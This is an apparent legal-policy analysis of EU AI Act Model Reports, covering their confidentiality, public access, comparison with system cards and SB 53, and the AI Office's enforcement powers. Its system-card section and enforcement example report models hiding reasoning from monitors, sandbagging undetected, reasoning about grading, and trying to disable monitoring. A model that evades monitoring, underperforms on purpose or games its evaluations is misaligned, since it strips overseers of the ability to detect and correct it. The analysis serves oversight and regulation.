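Article 55(3) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to any information obtained under Article 55, including trade secrets. The Code's recitals state that Article 78 also covers whatever signatories send to the AI Office under the safety chapter. This settles whether the rules protect Model Reports, which Article 55 does not mention and which companies file under a voluntary code.

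The European Union's *Article 78* has five paragraphs:

- **Paragraph 1** requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The protection of trade secrets has exceptions under a 2016 EU directive, for example for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.
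- **Paragraph 2** tells authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.
- **Paragraph 3** restricts the disclosure of information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or the Commission. It mainly concerns sensitive AI systems used by police, border and immigration authorities, so it will rarely affect a Model Report.
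- **Paragraph 4** preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, as well as duties to provide information under national criminal law. Confidentiality therefore does not prevent the Commission from warning member states about a dangerous model.
- **Paragraph 5** allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

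These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, along with the duties for general-purpose models. Some online copies of Article 78 give its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the 2025 date.

The duty to delete data could conflict with supervision, because officials may need a company's old reports for years to check whether its forecasts were accurate. The Office can probably justify keeping the reports for that purpose, but Article 78 sets no retention period. Companies, by contrast, must keep their detailed documentation for at least ten years after a model's release.

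Asserting a trade secret does not allow a signatory to withhold any part of its Model Report from the AI Office. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary" while a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. This criticism is largely misplaced for Model Reports, because "strictly necessary" in the Act limits what authorities may request, and a signatory has already promised to send the report without being asked. The criticism has more force when the Office wants information beyond the report, or when someone outside government wants to read the report.

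Legal protection is of little use if someone steals a report. A company can deliver its report through a secure channel, but the Commission then has to protect it, along with the reports of competing companies. A thief who broke into that collection could learn the known weaknesses of many of the world's most capable models at once. The Commission's security is therefore as important as the companies', although the Code's detailed security requirements apply only to the companies.

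### Who may read it

Under the AI Act, a reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the legal recipient of a Model Report is the whole institution. Neither the Code nor Article 78 specifies which officials may read the report. The Commission presumably limits access to staff who need it for their work, as it would with other sensitive files.

National authorities do not receive Model Reports automatically, though they may receive serious incident reports. Article 75(3) gives them an indirect route. For example, an authority investigating hiring software built on a general-purpose model may be unable to finish because it lacks information about the model. If it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever it considers relevant to whether the software complies with the Act.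 That might include a few pages of the Model Report on the model's tendencies, but is unlikely to include the section on biological weapons. The authority must keep what it receives confidential. Authorities will probably have little use for this route before December 2027, when the first of the postponed rules for high-risk systems begin to apply.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could also receive an excerpt of the report. Article 77 lets them obtain information about certain high-risk systems from the national authority if they need it for their work.

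The Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, has no automatic right to read Model Reports either. The Office can presumably show its members a report when they need it for their work, and Article 68 requires them to keep what they learn confidential. Under Article 92, the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The report would clearly be useful to them, since it explains how the company tested the model and what the company may have missed. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 would apply to these experts too, and to contractors such as the consortium that is developing biological tests for the Office.

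### Could a journalist or researcher obtain it?

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold, including those received from companies. Anyone who qualifies could therefore ask the Commission for a Model Report. The Commission should answer within 15 working days, and a requester who is refused can ask it to reconsider. The AI Office already receives access requests, including one from Carvalho asking which civil-society groups had helped to draft the Code.

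Under the regulation, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, defence or international relations, and it does not weigh these against the benefits of openness. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure".

Normally, the Commission must examine the document and release the parts that no exception covers. But the Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that an institution may presume a whole category of documents to be confidential (C-139/07 P, a state aid case). The requester must then rebut the presumption without having seen the document. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that in December 2024 the Commission added procedures under the Digital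 Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to its list of such categories, although no court had approved this. In internal guidance, the Commission also instructs staff to refuse access to some other files where the courts have "not (yet)" recognised a presumption. The Commission could try the same approach with Model Reports, although the environmental group ClientEarth has asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2024 rules.

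The closest ruling on record concerns X, the social network, which had to send the Commission an assessment of the risks its platform posed. A journalist asked for the document in September 2023. The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also its own investigation of the company. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) because the Commission had refused without assessing the document itself.

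The two sides disagreed about several points that would come up again with a Model Report:

- The Commission argued that X's report was part of its investigation file and that disclosure would take away X's right to remove confidential passages. The Ombudsman replied that the Commission could consult X about those passages and then had to make its own assessment.
- The Commission called the journalist's interest in scrutinising X a private one. The Ombudsman considered it a public interest, partly because new AI tools were developing so quickly.
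- The Commission feared that disclosure would damage its dialogue with platforms. The Ombudsman thought this unlikely, since the law obliges platforms to cooperate and the Commission can fine them if they do not.

The decision would only partly help someone requesting a Model Report. One of the Ombudsman's main reasons was that the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk assessments, so they cannot expect everything in them to stay secret, but neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a company to publish its full Model Report. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to comply, and the Commission had already rejected her recommendation. She closed the case in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request. After a similar delay, the developer would probably have replaced the model described in a Model Report several times.

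The correspondence in *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment* (2024) shows that the Commission also withheld the assessment of Wikipedia, which is run by a non-profit foundation. DG Connect handled the journalist's request for X's report and also houses the AI Office's safety unit, so the first answer to a request for a Model Report seems likely to be similar.

A requester who is refused could go to court, where the Commission sometimes loses. Eccles and Brzeziński (2026), in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*, report that the General Court ruled in March against a 2021 refusal to release pesticide documents. But a requester who won access to a Model Report would probably still receive a heavily redacted document. The public-security exception would cover most details of dangerous capabilities and security measures, and the commercial exception would cover much of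 the architecture and the six-month plan. The Commission would find it harder to justify withholding the company's account of how it made its decision, its choice of evaluators or the dates of its updates. A researcher might do better to ask only for a list of the reports the Office has received, with their dates and version numbers.

### Should more people be able to read it?

The danger of misuse is a strong reason to keep a full report secret, because it describes the limits of each safeguard, the attackers that the company's security is meant to stop, and how testers got dangerous answers out of the model. Even the five random samples from a biology test might contain instructions that nobody should publish. The best reply is that this danger justifies removing particular passages, as companies already may in their public summaries, but not hiding why the company considered a risk acceptable,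 unless that explanation would itself help an attacker.

The same reply works for trade secrets, though less well. A competitor could learn a lot from a few sentences about a company's new scaling law or its training plans for the next six months, and the company could not undo the disclosure. But such information usually becomes less valuable to competitors over time. The Commission could release some of it a year or two later, when it would still help researchers check how well the company had predicted its models' abilities.

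Companies may also write less frankly if they expect the public to read the report. Their lawyers might remove an admission that a filter often fails, or replace a precise account of when it fails with a vague one.

The Ombudsman's reply that the law obliges platforms to cooperate anyway is weaker when applied to Model Reports. Signatories joined the Code voluntarily and could leave it. A fine can punish a company for refusing to answer a question, but it is much less effective at getting the company to disclose a weakness that nobody has asked about. The need for candour is therefore probably the best argument for keeping the full reports confidential.

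The main argument for wider access is that outsiders could check the report. The responsible unit of the AI Office is small, and a single report may contain results from dozens of specialised tests. A university virologist might quickly notice that a biology test was too easy to show anything. The public also bears the risks that the company has judged acceptable. The requester in *X's DSA risk assessment* compared such documents to health inspectors' reports on restaurants, which let customers decide for themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a model report, unlike a hygiene report, could help someone cause the harm it describes.

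Defenders of secrecy can point out that independent evaluators and the Scientific Panel already provide some outside checking without publication. But the company chooses the evaluators who test its model before release, and the panel sees only what the Commission shows it. A better compromise would be to let additional qualified researchers read the reports under a duty of confidentiality and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. The DSA already requires large platforms to give researchers access to some of their data. The Commission would have to decide which researchers to trust with Model Reports, and each additional reader would make a leak slightly more likely.

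## How does the report differ from a public system card?

Most people will never see a Model Report. They usually learn about a new model's risks from its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers were publishing system cards before the AI Act became law, and the Act does not require them. The two documents may share many test results, but they have different readers and follow different rules.

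| | Model Report | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Timing | By release on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No EU deadline, usually release day |
| Required contents | Everything in Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the Code | None under EU law; a short list under California law |
| What the company may leave out | Only what national security laws oblige it to remove | Almost anything under EU law |
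| Duty to update | When something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks, and usually every six months for the most capable models | None under EU law |
| Legal consequence | Helps show compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act | None by itself under the AI Act; California penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

### The public summary

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, signatories publish a summarised version of a Model Report, and of any updates, "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A system card could also serve as this public summary.

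The summary must describe, at a high level, the company's safety and security measures and the results of its risk assessment. Under the Code's glossary, risk assessment includes deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so the summary should at least include that decision. The company can leave out the reasoning behind the decision, the conditions under which that reasoning would fail, the specification of intended behaviour, the test samples and the six-month plan.

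A company may remove material from the summary to keep its safeguards and security effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. Suppose a report states that a filter blocks 97% of dangerous biology requests but often misses those written in a particular code. The summary could mention the filter and its general limits without revealing the code. The company could also remove details of a new training method as a trade secret, though it can't do this in the version for the AI Office. It does not have to mark what it has removed from the summary. But it can't use either reason to remove the test results altogether, because the summary must include at least a high-level description of them.

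A company doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The Code does not explain this exemption, but presumably the public gains little from a second summary if the new model adds no material risk. That reasoning works for a smaller version of a flagship model whose summary is public. It is less convincing if the reference model was on sale before July 2025, because such a model can serve as a reference without having had a Model Report. The public might then have no summary of either model.

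The exemption is also ambiguous. Companies judge similarity separately for each risk, and Measure 10.2 does not specify whether a model has to qualify on every risk. The exemption from six-monthly updates does specify this, so a company could argue that the drafters deliberately left it out here. But it would be odd if a company didn't have to publish anything about a model's much greater ability in biology because the model was no better at hacking than its predecessor.

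### When is a summary necessary?

The word "necessary" leaves companies a lot of room to avoid publishing a summary. The Code does not specify who decides whether a summary is necessary, when it is due or whom it should help. A company could argue that nobody needs a public summary to assess or mitigate the risks, because the AI Office already has the full report, outside evaluators have tested the model, and business customers receive technical documentation. If that argument holds, companies would almost never have to publish one.

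That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the Code. If summaries were almost never necessary, the drafters would have had little reason to exempt similarly safe models. The recitals also recognise the importance of involving academics and civil society in understanding a model's effects, and these groups can hardly contribute without information about the model. And a summary can be required because it is necessary to *assess* a risk, even if it does not directly reduce that risk.

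The case for publication is strongest when people outside the company have to act on the information. If anyone can download a model, the businesses that run it need to know which filters the developer's safety case assumed. The developer may not know who these businesses are, so it may be unable to tell them privately. The case is weaker for a model supplied to one customer under a detailed contract. For a popular chatbot, outside researchers could probably improve the assessment, but the company could still argue that their help is useful but not necessary.

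The AI Office can at least ask a company why it did not publish a summary. The company's decision that none was necessary is plausibly one of the key decisions that signatories must record under Measure 10.1. But without guidance on what "necessary" means, the Office would have trouble proving the company wrong.

### Two current cards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. OpenAI released its latest flagship on 17 November, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as a "new frontier model for your hardest projects". Both companies had also published long system cards in early September, Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. Those cards show in more detail what the companies are willing to make public.

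Of the Model Report's contents, the cards cover test results best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives findings on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, covert influence campaigns and misalignment, which correspond roughly to the Code's four named risks. It also compares the model's capabilities with those of earlier models, as Measure 7.1 requires in a Model Report. On cyber tests, for example, Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

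OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Harmful manipulation is not one of them. OpenAI still has to analyse that risk for its Model Report because the Code names it, regardless of what OpenAI publishes about manipulation elsewhere.

Both companies also distinguish between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, and each section states which one Anthropic tested. An official could use this to see how much the safeguards change the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card covers two models, Astra and the cheaper Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both are at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry,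 but only Astra is at "High" for self-improvement.

The cards even include the kind of information Measure 7.5 requires on changes to the wider risk landscape, such as model reasoning becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its best models at controlling the contents of its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Readers of both cards can see that the two companies have a similar problem.

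### What the cards cover only in part

The reasons for release are harder to find in one place. On biological risk, Anthropic gives an argument as well as a score. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known weapons but not new ones, because the model still has several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. On misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the assessment that catastrophic harm is unlikely. In the Fable 5.1 card, it says it raised this risk from "very low" to "low" after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. A Model Report must include or refer to the whole argument, including the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold.

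The cards and the Code can also use the same words differently. Anthropic reports a "temporarily wider safety margin" for Opus 5.5, meaning that its filters against hacking are stricter than usual and block some harmless requests. In a Model Report, the safety margin is the allowance for error and change. Strict filters may help provide it, but the company would still have to explain how large it is and why it is enough.

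OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber offence, the highest risk level in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The Code requires at least one risk tier that the model has *not* reached, so OpenAI's report would need a tier above Critical, or a different set of tiers, for cyber offence. The rating alone does not show at what level of risk OpenAI would stop. OpenAI's separate framework for legal requirements may provide the missing tier or tiers.

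The descriptions of the models are fairly brief. Anthropic lists the sources of Fable 5.1's training data, including public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra's data is shorter and mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information. Neither company describes the model's architecture in these passages, although Measure 7.1 requires a high-level description of it in the Model Report. Both companies publish a separate specification of how they intend their models to behave.

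Published examples also can't replace the random samples in a Model Report. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added extracts from the model's reasoning to the system card, showing cases where the model had thought about how it would be graded. The extracts help readers understand the behaviour, but OpenAI chose them as illustrations, so they don't indicate how often it occurs.

The cards give useful information about outside testing, including its limits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's external evaluators. METR (2026) reports having access for 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement, and using five tasks. The Code usually calls for 20 business days, although that period also has to cover designing the tests and analysing the results. METR examined only whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic.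 It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with Anthropic's own thresholds or assess the model's alignment.

METR drafted its summary for the card, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the Model Report, Anthropic would have to attach any available report from METR itself, subject to confidentiality agreements, and an official could then compare it with the summary in the card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also has sections on outside evaluations of alignment, by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

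### What is missing, and what it shows

A Model Report must cover how the company protects the model's parameters from theft and what development it plans over the next six months. The contents list of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, which is about 210 pages long, has no heading for either. OpenAI gives some security information in the GPT-6 Astra card, such as that it encrypts saved copies of the model and has tightened access to them, but this is much less than a stated Security Goal and an account of how the company meets it.

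These gaps do not show that the Model Reports are incomplete. A company has good reasons to keep its security measures and training plans out of a public document, and it may have described them fully to the AI Office. Likewise, a detailed card does not prove that the company filed a complete report or filed it on time.

A card can also contain a lot that the Code does not require. The Fable 5.1 card has 27 pages on the model's welfare, including interviews with the model about its circumstances. OpenAI reports how well GPT-6 Astra answers health questions and responds to teenage users. Readers looking for evidence on systemic risk have to find it among this other material.

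Companies can choose whether to keep their system cards up to date. OpenAI made six dated entries in the GPT-6 Astra card's change log in September. One corrected health test results that a configuration error had affected, and another added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Under the Code, a new use like this could require an updated Model Report before launch, whereas OpenAI could decide what to add to the card and when.

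Publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the GPT-6.2 card, appeared four days after the card's release. A Model Report contains more evidence than a public card, but the AI Office has far fewer people to read it.

### Public disclosure before the Code

Companies were already publishing part of this information before they signed the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searched companies' public documents for passages matching the safety measures in the Code's third draft, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This suggests that the drafters largely wrote existing practice into the Code, at least in outline.

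The study is weaker evidence of how much companies did. A company can describe a measure in a sentence without applying it to every model, and Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge legal compliance. They also worked from a draft with 16 safety commitments, which the final chapter reduced to ten. Practice also varied widely between companies. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute graded seven developers and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

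### What signatories say about their filings

*Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) sets out OpenAI's approach to the Code and was published two days before enforcement began. In it, OpenAI points to its system cards, its public Model Spec, its work with outside testers and two frameworks. One of these, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI's practices fit legal requirements such as the Code. OpenAI lists "model reporting" among the areas its frameworks cover, but does not say whether it has filed any Model Reports, how many it has filed or whether it will publish summaries of them.

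OpenAI also has an online form where businesses that build on its models can request documentation about a model under the AI Act. The form does not give them a right to see a Model Report.

Anthropic uses a single Frontier Compliance Framework for both the Code and California's law. In the Fable 5.1 card, it explains that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its systemic risk judgements and launch decisions. Measure 7.2 requires a company to describe this process for each model. Anthropic also names Anthropic Ireland, Limited in the card as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area.

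Anthropic publishes short summaries of its models on its Transparency Hub website under the title "Model Report", but these are not the document that Commitment 7 requires. The entry for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, is a table that lists the release date, acceptable uses and the services through which people can use the model. It refers readers to the system card for test results on the model's capabilities.

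The other large signatories have said less publicly about how they report. When Google agreed to sign in July 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. That concern applies more to publication than to confidential filing. xAI's statement on signing the safety chapter discussed the Code's merits but not how the company would report. The Commission's list shows that Mistral AI signed the Code, but not whether the company has a model that requires a report.

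Neither the filed Model Reports nor a count of them appears to be public, and the Code does not require the AI Office to publish either. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could serve as a rough substitute for the count. If a listed model is on the EU market and its provider has signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, the provider should have filed a report covering it.

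### California's transparency report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further than the Code on publication. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, whether or not anyone considers publication necessary. The requirement applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

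Every such developer has to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and give people a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, and the results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- what else they did to follow their own safety framework.

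SB 53 expressly allows a developer to include all this in a system card, and Anthropic seems to do so. The opening pages of the Fable 5.1 card state that the model is multilingual and produces only text, refer to the rules on its use, and give a way to contact the company. These details would add little to a technical account of risk, but they closely match California's list.

One public document can serve as both California's transparency report and the EU summary, if the company covers what each requires. California defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A campaign to manipulate voters would normally fall outside that definition, but the Code names harmful manipulation as a risk, so the company would have to cover it for the EU. Measure 10.2 also requires the company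 to describe its security measures.

California has stricter rules on redaction than the Code. A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. A company that writes one document for both California and the EU would have to follow this rule, so it would tell European readers more about what it removed than the Code requires.

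A public system card could replace the full Model Report only if the company was willing to publish everything the report must contain. The Code allows a company to file by sending the AI Office a public link, but the linked document would need all the required contents, including the test samples and the six-month plan. Writing the full report first and preparing the public version from it is more practical, and would also make it easier to keep the two consistent.

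Consistency matters because California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company told the AI Office that a safeguard often failed but told the public that it was highly reliable, the Model Report could be damaging evidence against the company if California's authorities could obtain a copy.

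California also covers some models that have no filing deadline under the Code because the company never releases them. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential too, so the public gains little from them.

The dispute over the word "necessary" matters less for the largest American developers, because SB 53 requires them to publish a report on their most powerful models anyway. It matters more for models between the two thresholds. If a European signatory trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, it would generally have to give the AI Office a Model Report, but SB 53 would not cover the model. Whether the public received a summary would then depend on Measure 10.2 and the company's view of what is necessary.

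## What can the AI Office do with a report?

The Code has no approval step for Model Reports, so a company may release its model without the AI Office's consent. A lack of objection from officials does not mean they agree with the report. But by filing, the company gives the AI Office its written argument and some of the evidence for it, and the office can then ask questions, test the model, order changes and impose fines. Those powers come from the AI Act and also apply to companies that have not signed the Code.

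### From a worrying sample to a formal request

Suppose a provider reports that its model tried to switch off its monitoring in fewer than 1% of test runs, and uses this as part of its argument that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable. One of the five random samples from that test shows such an attempt. If the true rate were 1%, five samples would include an attempt only about 5% of the time, so an official would have some reason to doubt the figure.

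The easiest response is to ask the company informally. Under the Code, the company must supply more samples on request. Suppose the Office asks for 300 runs and finds the behaviour in 18 of them, or 6%. The company may have an explanation, such as having counted only successful attempts. It might also correct the report and show that its safety margin allows for the higher rate.

If the answers are evasive, the Commission can send a formal request for information under Article 91. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists model reports among the documents the Commission can demand, so it could also use this power against a signatory that never filed one. When a report exists, the request can be much more precise. Officials can ask for every record from a named test and the rule for counting an attempt, rather than asking in general terms how the company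 tests for loss of control.

A company that ignores the first request can expect a second one and then a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology.

### Testing the model itself

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. According to the copy of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, it can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after the Scientific Panel has issued a formal alert.

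Providers submit Model Reports under the Code, not Article 91, so officials who find a report inadequate would probably have to send a formal request before they could use the compliance ground. The other ground requires no such request, and the words "in particular" suggest that the Office need not wait for the panel. In the example, the 6% rate would be a good reason to investigate straight away.

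*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the European Commission demand the model's parameters, its source code and access to the computers that run it, up to everything the company's own employees can use. That would presumably include a version without refusal training. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could learn which tests they ran and train its next model to pass them.

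The report saves the evaluators time. Its list of versions shows them which ones to ask for, and its account of elicitation lets them repeat the company's own test before they try harder ones. If they get 6% and the company reported less than 1%, they can look for the cause in the set-up.

The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is awkward because the organisations with the most experience testing frontier models are often the ones that companies hire for their own reports. The rule does not automatically exclude them, but Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as already thin. The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, without an open call.

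### Orders, recalls and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a troubling report alone is not enough.

The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. The wording could come from the Model Report. For example, if a company wrote in its report that its justification would fail above a 1% rate, it could commit to suspending the model's use as an agent if the rate rose above 1%. Once that commitment was binding, the Commission could enforce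 what had been a failure condition in a confidential document.

The European Commission's implementing regulation contains the nearest thing to a veto. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. A report showing that a company did no adversarial testing might be enough. The company might challenge the order in court, because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act about conducting evaluations and fining proceedings. The Commission might then have to show that those provisions also allow it to block a model.

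The maximum fine, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. An unofficial copy, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, shows the four grounds for a fine:

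- the provider infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- it failed to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- it failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Article 101 applies the same maximum fine to all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but those figures match Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities. Negligence is enough for a fine under Article 101, so a company could not defend a false figure merely by showing that nobody meant to deceive.

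Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole case file without redactions, under strict terms. If the Commission put rivals' Model Reports in the file to show what good testing looks like, those lawyers could probably read them too.

The Commission has five years from the conduct at issue to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A report from March 2027 could therefore still be used as evidence in the 2030s.

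### Can the Commission fine a company for a misleading report?

If the company in the example knew that "fewer than 1%" was false, the Commission could clearly fine it for giving that figure in answer to an Article 91 request. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine it for putting the figure in a report that nobody had formally requested.

The wording gives the Commission a reasonable case for fining providers over false information that it did not request. In the second ground in Article 101, the words "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" follow a comma and do not mention a request. Article 99 penalises false information given to national authorities "in reply to a request". The absence of that phrase from Article 101 suggests that the legislature did not intend the same limit there.

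The company would reply that the whole ground concerns Article 91. The European Commission's summary of Article 101 refers to providers that "do not properly provide requested information", although the summary has no legal force. EU courts also require a clear legal basis for a penalty, which favours the company where the text is ambiguous.

The broader reading seems to fit the wording better, but no court has ruled on the point, and the Commission would be taking a risk if it based a large fine on that reading.

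The Office can easily avoid the argument by sending an Article 91 request that asks the company to confirm that particular statements in its report are correct and complete. If the company repeats the false figure, the second ground plainly applies. If it corrects the figure, officials have the information they needed. Sending a short request like this after every filing would largely close the gap.

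A false statement may also hide a breach of Article 55, such as inadequate testing, which the Commission can fine under the first ground. If the Commission closed a case based on misleading information, it can reopen the case even if it had not requested that information.

### What does breaking a voluntary Code amount to?

The first ground covers infringements of the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. The Commission therefore cannot fine a signatory solely for breaking a commitment in the Code, such as by filing a report a week late or sending four samples instead of five.

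The breach matters mainly as evidence. A signatory that departs from the Code has to show compliance with Article 55 some other way, as a non-signatory does. Suppose two reports both lack results on harmful manipulation. One company ran good tests and left out the results by mistake, so it can send them the next day. The other never tested for manipulation, and has probably breached its legal duty to evaluate the model and assess its risks. The Office has to ask each company about the gap to find out whether it is trivial or serious.

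A signatory could also lose the lighter scrutiny that comes with signing. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that haven't signed can expect more requests and more detailed ones. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but a company that had ignored its commitments would probably not get a reduction for having made them.

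### The first requests for information

The Commission first used Article 91 three weeks after enforcement began, when it sent letters to providers. According to Mätzler, the letters were dated 24 August 2026 and titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

One strand concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that its questions covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other strand concerned copyright and transparency, including the training data summaries that many companies had not published properly.

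A good Model Report already contains answers to most of the safety questions. The Commission still has a reason to ask them again in a formal request, because it can clearly fine a company for a misleading answer to such a request.

The usual figure for recipients is "more than 30". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and the AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), apply it to all the companies that received requests, in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv applies it only to the copyright strand. The number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is therefore not public and could be quite small.

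Accounts also conflict on who the recipients were, and the Commission has not published their names. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but said that others had not because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a similar account from Agence Europe, that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that both companies were already in talks with the Commission by 31 July. That makes them unlikely to have been the main targets in August, though it does not rule them out.

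In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the article, the Office sent them requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In the quoted remarks, Virkkunen names neither company and lists much the same subjects as in August. So the Commission has confirmed requests to some frontier developers, but the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them comes from Euronews. The two companies may also have received their requests later than the others.

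If the Office did leave its closest contacts out of the August round, it had a sensible reason, since it could already talk to them. But those companies build some of the most capable models, and it is as doubtful that they could be penalised for a misleading answer in an informal conversation as for a misleading report.

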